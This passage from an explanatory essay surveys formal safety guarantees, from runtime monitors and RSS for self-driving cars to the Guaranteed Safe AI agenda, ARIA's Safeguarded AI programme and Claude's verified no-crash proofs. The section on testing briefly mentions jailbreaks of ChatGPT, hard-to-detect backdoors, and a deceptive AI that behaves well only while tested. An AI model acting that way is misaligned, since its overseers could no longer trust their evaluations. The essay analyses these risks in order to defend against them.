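3. It finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can still escape by braking or swerving.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
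5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the trajectory up to that point. Otherwise it keeps to its last verified plan, including the fail-safe manoeuvre at the end.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. In each later cycle it either has a new verified plan or still has the old one, so it always has a safe plan to follow. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner works, so engineers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof.

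The monitor predicts the movements of other road users quickly by using simplified models that can move more freely than real cars and pedestrians, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*. These models over-approximate the possible movements, which is safe but could make the car too cautious.

Pek and Althoff tested the monitor in 127 drives with a BMW. In one drive, they used a malicious planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side, and the monitor stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In tests with moving road users, they simulated the users' movement.

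They also tested whether the monitor was too cautious by running it on recordings of a human driving in city traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the monitor would have intervened after 101 of 6,157 checks. About half of these interventions were justified, mostly because the driver was following too closely. Most false alarms occurred because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds. These figures suggest a car can have such a monitor without becoming impractical to drive.

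### Safe distances and other drivers

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five principles: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others fail to give it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

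The first principle becomes a formula for the minimum safe gap between two cars driving in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate c while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

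Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must brake at b or harder after the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than c. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a KeYmaera X proof of RSS for motion along the road.

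The proof guarantees safety only if its parameters match real conditions. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 45 metres, so a car that keeps 40 may crash. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe gap is 59 metres. Assuming that every car might brake extremely hard would cover more cases, but the required gaps would be too large for traffic to flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values.

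Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness because it relies on other drivers obeying traffic law. Their method can adjust its predictions when it detects a driver breaking a rule, but a sudden violation can still cause a crash. The monitor then helps to establish legal fault but does not protect the passengers.

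### The perception problem

The proofs above take the positions and speeds of nearby objects as given. Pek and Althoff, for example, assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view. A monitor cannot brake for a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. The detector has no specification to verify it against, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

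One response is to put a contract between perception and control. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return, as the University of York's *Developing safe automated driving* explains. Perception might guarantee that its distance estimates are never more than 2 metres too long. The controller would then add 2 metres to the 40-metre gap, and the proof would still hold. A margin works well for small measurement errors, but it can't make up for an object that the detector misses completely. Someone also has to show that the detector meets its guarantee, and without a formal definition they have to use test data.

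Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues try to reduce the data needed for validation by using redundant sensors. They aim for at most one fatality in a billion hours and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The arithmetic is plausible if the sensors fail independently. Two systems that each miss an object once in 32,000 hours would both miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and roughly 100,000 hours without a miss would support the 32,000-hour figure for each. But fog or glare can affect both systems. If just 1 percent of one system's misses coincide with misses by the other, joint failures occur once in 3.2 million hours, about 300 times as often as if the misses were independent.

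*Certified Control* argues that conventional monitors are inadequate for autonomous vehicles. In its design, the main system must send the monitor a certificate to support each proposed action, such as laser-scanner (LiDAR) readings that show a clear lane ahead. The monitor checks this evidence without having to trust the network that selected it. This helps with obstacles that reflect laser light, because the monitor has to check only whether something is there, not whether it is a pedestrian. The check still depends on the scanner working properly.

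Another approach is to search for perception failures in simulation. Sanjit Seshia and colleagues use Scenic, a language in which engineers formally describe a class of scenes, such as a broken-down car at varying distances and in different weather. A program generates scenes from the description and searches for ones in which the complete system, including perception, violates its specification. In one failure, the perception software estimated that an object 30 metres away was at 14.5 metres. Engineers can add images from these failures to the training data or redesign the controller to tolerate the error.

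The specification in these simulated tests concerns the vehicle's behaviour, such as its distance from an obstacle, so nobody has to define a pedestrian in pixels. The simulator already has the position of every object. But a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, and simulated images differ from real ones.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator that is accurate for one driving policy can be wrong for another. Suppose a new policy has a one-in-100-million chance of doing something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. Tests of the old policy would not have shown whether the simulator models that reaction correctly, so engineers would have to validate the simulator again whenever they retrain the planner.

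## Guaranteed safe AI: extending proofs to general-purpose systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees for general-purpose AI systems. Engineers can describe the dangers of following another car with a few distances and speeds, but nobody can list the dangers of a general-purpose system as simply, since it might both write software and plan laboratory experiments. The paper's 17 authors include Russell and Tegmark, as well as Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who works on Scenic. This position paper argues for a research agenda and contains no experiments.

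### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three ingredients:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces evidence that outsiders can check.

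This is again a theorem of the form "if φ then ψ", with the world model as φ, but ψ is broader. An ACAS Xu property relates a network's inputs to its outputs, whereas "this system never injures anyone" relates the outputs to what happens afterwards, so stating it formally requires a world model.

The AI can remain a black box. The verifier can analyse the whole system in advance, or check each output before it takes effect and block any that fails.

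The world model can leave out anything irrelevant to the specification, and some parts can be more rigorous than others. Engineers might model a sensor precisely and the system's social effects only roughly. People are especially hard to model, because an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be a general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing actions a person might take and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Pek and Althoff's monitor treats other road users similarly.

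Specifications get harder to write as the task gets more open-ended. A chatbot could be required never to give harmful advice, but whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would call for a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler proxy for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises against it.

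Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. Suppose a plan can unfold in a million equally likely ways in the world model. If the verifier shows that none of them violates the specification, it has a full proof. If it shows that at most 50 do, it has a sound upper bound of 1 in 20,000 on the probability of a violation. It could also sample cases at random and estimate the fraction that violate the specification. This estimate converges on the true value as the sample grows, but with any finite sample it may be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues include such estimates in their definition, but they reserve the term "strong" for verifiers that can at least calculate how much remains unchecked after a finite run.

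### The argument against relying on tests

Developers currently vet their most capable models mainly by testing, including "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

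Their main argument is that, as with test miles, a test result holds only if later inputs resemble the tested ones. Attackers look for inputs that testers missed. The AI can also change the conditions it operates in. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. And a deceptive system could detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

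This shows that testing alone cannot give a guarantee, but it does not show that proofs are feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. Bridge builders had a theory of loads and materials, but there is no comparable theory of how trained networks behave in new situations. The paper recommends using testing and formal methods together, since tests are available now.

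In June 2026, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. According to TIC's en la Web's *NIST acaba de demostrar matemáticamente que tus guardrails de IA siempre fallarán* (2026), the theorem is that no finite set of guardrails is robust against adversarial prompts. That would be a reason not to rely on a fixed list of filters, but it would not rule out every safety proof. Mathematicians still prove particular theorems even though Gödel showed that formal systems of arithmetic leave some statements undecided. Whether the NIST result limits guaranteed safe AI depends on the proof's definition of a guardrail and its assumptions about what an attacker can do.

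### A self-driving car as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. The self-driving car application is one of the closest to existing practice.

The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority. Not hitting a pedestrian might rank above staying in lane, so the car may cross a lane marking to avoid someone. A smaller set of core rules applies when the car leaves the conditions it was built for.

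The world model is a set of scenarios covering the road layout, the weather, other road users and the rest of the car's equipment. Experts write some parts of it, and other parts come from data.

Neural networks can handle perception, prediction, planning and control. As in the Scenic tests, the specification concerns the whole car, so the verifier uses a description of the detector's errors and does not have to prove that the detector recognises pedestrians.

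Suppose the detector misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather. The verifier proves that the car never hits a pedestrian it has detected, and that emergency braking prevents all but 1 in 1,000 collisions with those it has missed. The probability of hitting a given pedestrian is then at most

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million.

This bound is sound relative to the world model, but that model assumes an error rate for the detector based on tests. If fog raises the rate to 1 in 100, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000. The design therefore includes a runtime monitor that checks whether the model's assumptions still hold and switches to a backup system if they do not.

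### Proofs that start from the hardware

A proof about software assumes that the hardware works as described. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, so in 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed starting the proofs with the hardware. In their scheme, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, simple devices such as sensors and memory chips come with physics-based proofs that they meet their specifications, along with a protocol that reveals failure or tampering. Engineers combine these devices into larger "provably compliant systems", whose proofs build on those for their parts.

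Some of the suggested uses need only short specifications. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Another is an AI chip that works only in a permitted location or stops after a set time. Such a chip would limit where or for how long a model runs without anyone having to understand the model.

Tegmark and Omohundro also want to replace some neural networks with conventional programs. An AI could write the program directly, or interpretability tools could extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into code a prover can handle. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that modelling the world will often be easier than understanding the network, as in chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. They regard this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between fields.

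### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a practical trial, the Safeguarded AI programme, which started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis (Ammann, May 2026), says that ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that checks what the AI proposes to do.

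The plan included £18 million for machine-learning research to give AI systems the skills this workflow needed. ARIA dropped the award in November 2025, just before applications were due to close. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought AI systems would soon gain many of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have chosen none of the applicants.

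The money went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. The tools were originally for controlling physical systems, but ARIA expanded them to cover software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, because power grids and water systems that once communicated over dedicated wires now use the internet, where AI is making sophisticated attacks available to more people. He also expected results sooner in information technology, because feedback there is faster.

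Nora Ammann, the current director, kept this direction in the 2026 thesis and put cybersecurity first. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that verified software can withstand sustained attack, but the work needed to verify a system grows steeply with its size. Ammann expects AI to reduce that work. The thesis also describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as "less likely" than before, so Ammann's programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

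Much work remains on neural controllers. Ammann concedes that directly proving that a network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. The thesis proposes training neural certificates that a small trusted program can check. These certificates are learned functions related to the Lyapunov functions used for vehicles. Another option is to certify a main controller, runtime monitor and backup controller together. These are possible later applications, alongside energy, transport and medical devices.

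The change of course makes useful results by 2027 more likely, but those results will provide less evidence about whether the original idea works. A firewall is conventional software with a fairly precise job, so verifying one would not show whether a gatekeeper can judge the plans of a general-purpose AI.

### Claude's proofs about ordinary software

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

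The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each of these "fuzz tests" already implies that the program should handle any input without failing, and Anthropic turned that specification into a formal statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved for 239 entry points that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test exhaustively.

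The work took a few weeks. The proofs come to about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody has to read them or trust Claude, because the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checks every step. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat.

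The guarantee assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed memory budget, and it treats each program as a single thread. It covers only the chosen entry points, so the libraries may have bugs elsewhere. A program that exits normally can still give the wrong answer. Some targets needed code changes, and Claude could not prove the guarantee for others.

x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers, is much more common than RISC-V and harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running as a Linux process. Both projects verify compiled code, so neither has to assume the compiler is free of bugs.

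None of this verifies a model's learned weights. As with seL4, a proof about the software that runs a neural network would hold for both a safe model and a dangerous one, because the software treats the weights as data. But easier software proofs help with the conventional parts of a guaranteed safe system, such as the monitor and the backup controller.

Anthropic's project also fits the 2024 framework well. The processor and operating system form the world model, "no crash" is the specification, Rocq is the verifier, and an unverified AI produces output that must pass the verifier. The project worked in a world that people designed and documented, which is the easiest kind to model.

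### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that the physical world has no complete formal model. A proof about symbols applies to a real laboratory or a human body only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this. They write that even with perfect knowledge of physics, we could not tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed.

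One of their paper's three replies to the objection is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model also meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This answers the claim that a model must be complete, but ε has to be very small. A system that takes one step per second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year, so a 99 percent guarantee for the year requires an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the earlier formula for failure-free testing, supporting that value with 95 percent confidence takes roughly 10 billion steps without an error, or about 300 years of observation. Engineering knowledge can replace most of that testing for a processor, but it is hard to see what could replace it for human behaviour.

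Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That is plausible, but the AI's model might be encoded in weights that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs to predict only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have one remaining reply, that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators can inspect and dispute them. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing because they think it needs no model, but it is no reason to expect the assumptions to be true.

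Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for his contributions to their paper, argues that formal verification only moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They add that many valuable tasks need only simple specifications.

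Events since 2024 support both sides. Anthropic's proofs confirm that simple specifications can be valuable, since "no crash on any input" rules out a large class of security holes. But the fuzz tests had already supplied those specifications, and writing them is where work remains. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing from a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann likewise expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and part of ARIA's programme aims to help people write and audit them.

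Making proofs easier to produce would solve only part of the problem of keeping the DNA synthesiser safe. Claude could perhaps prove that the synthesiser's control software rejects every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but deciding which other sequences are dangerous enough to add to the list would still require biologists and experiments.
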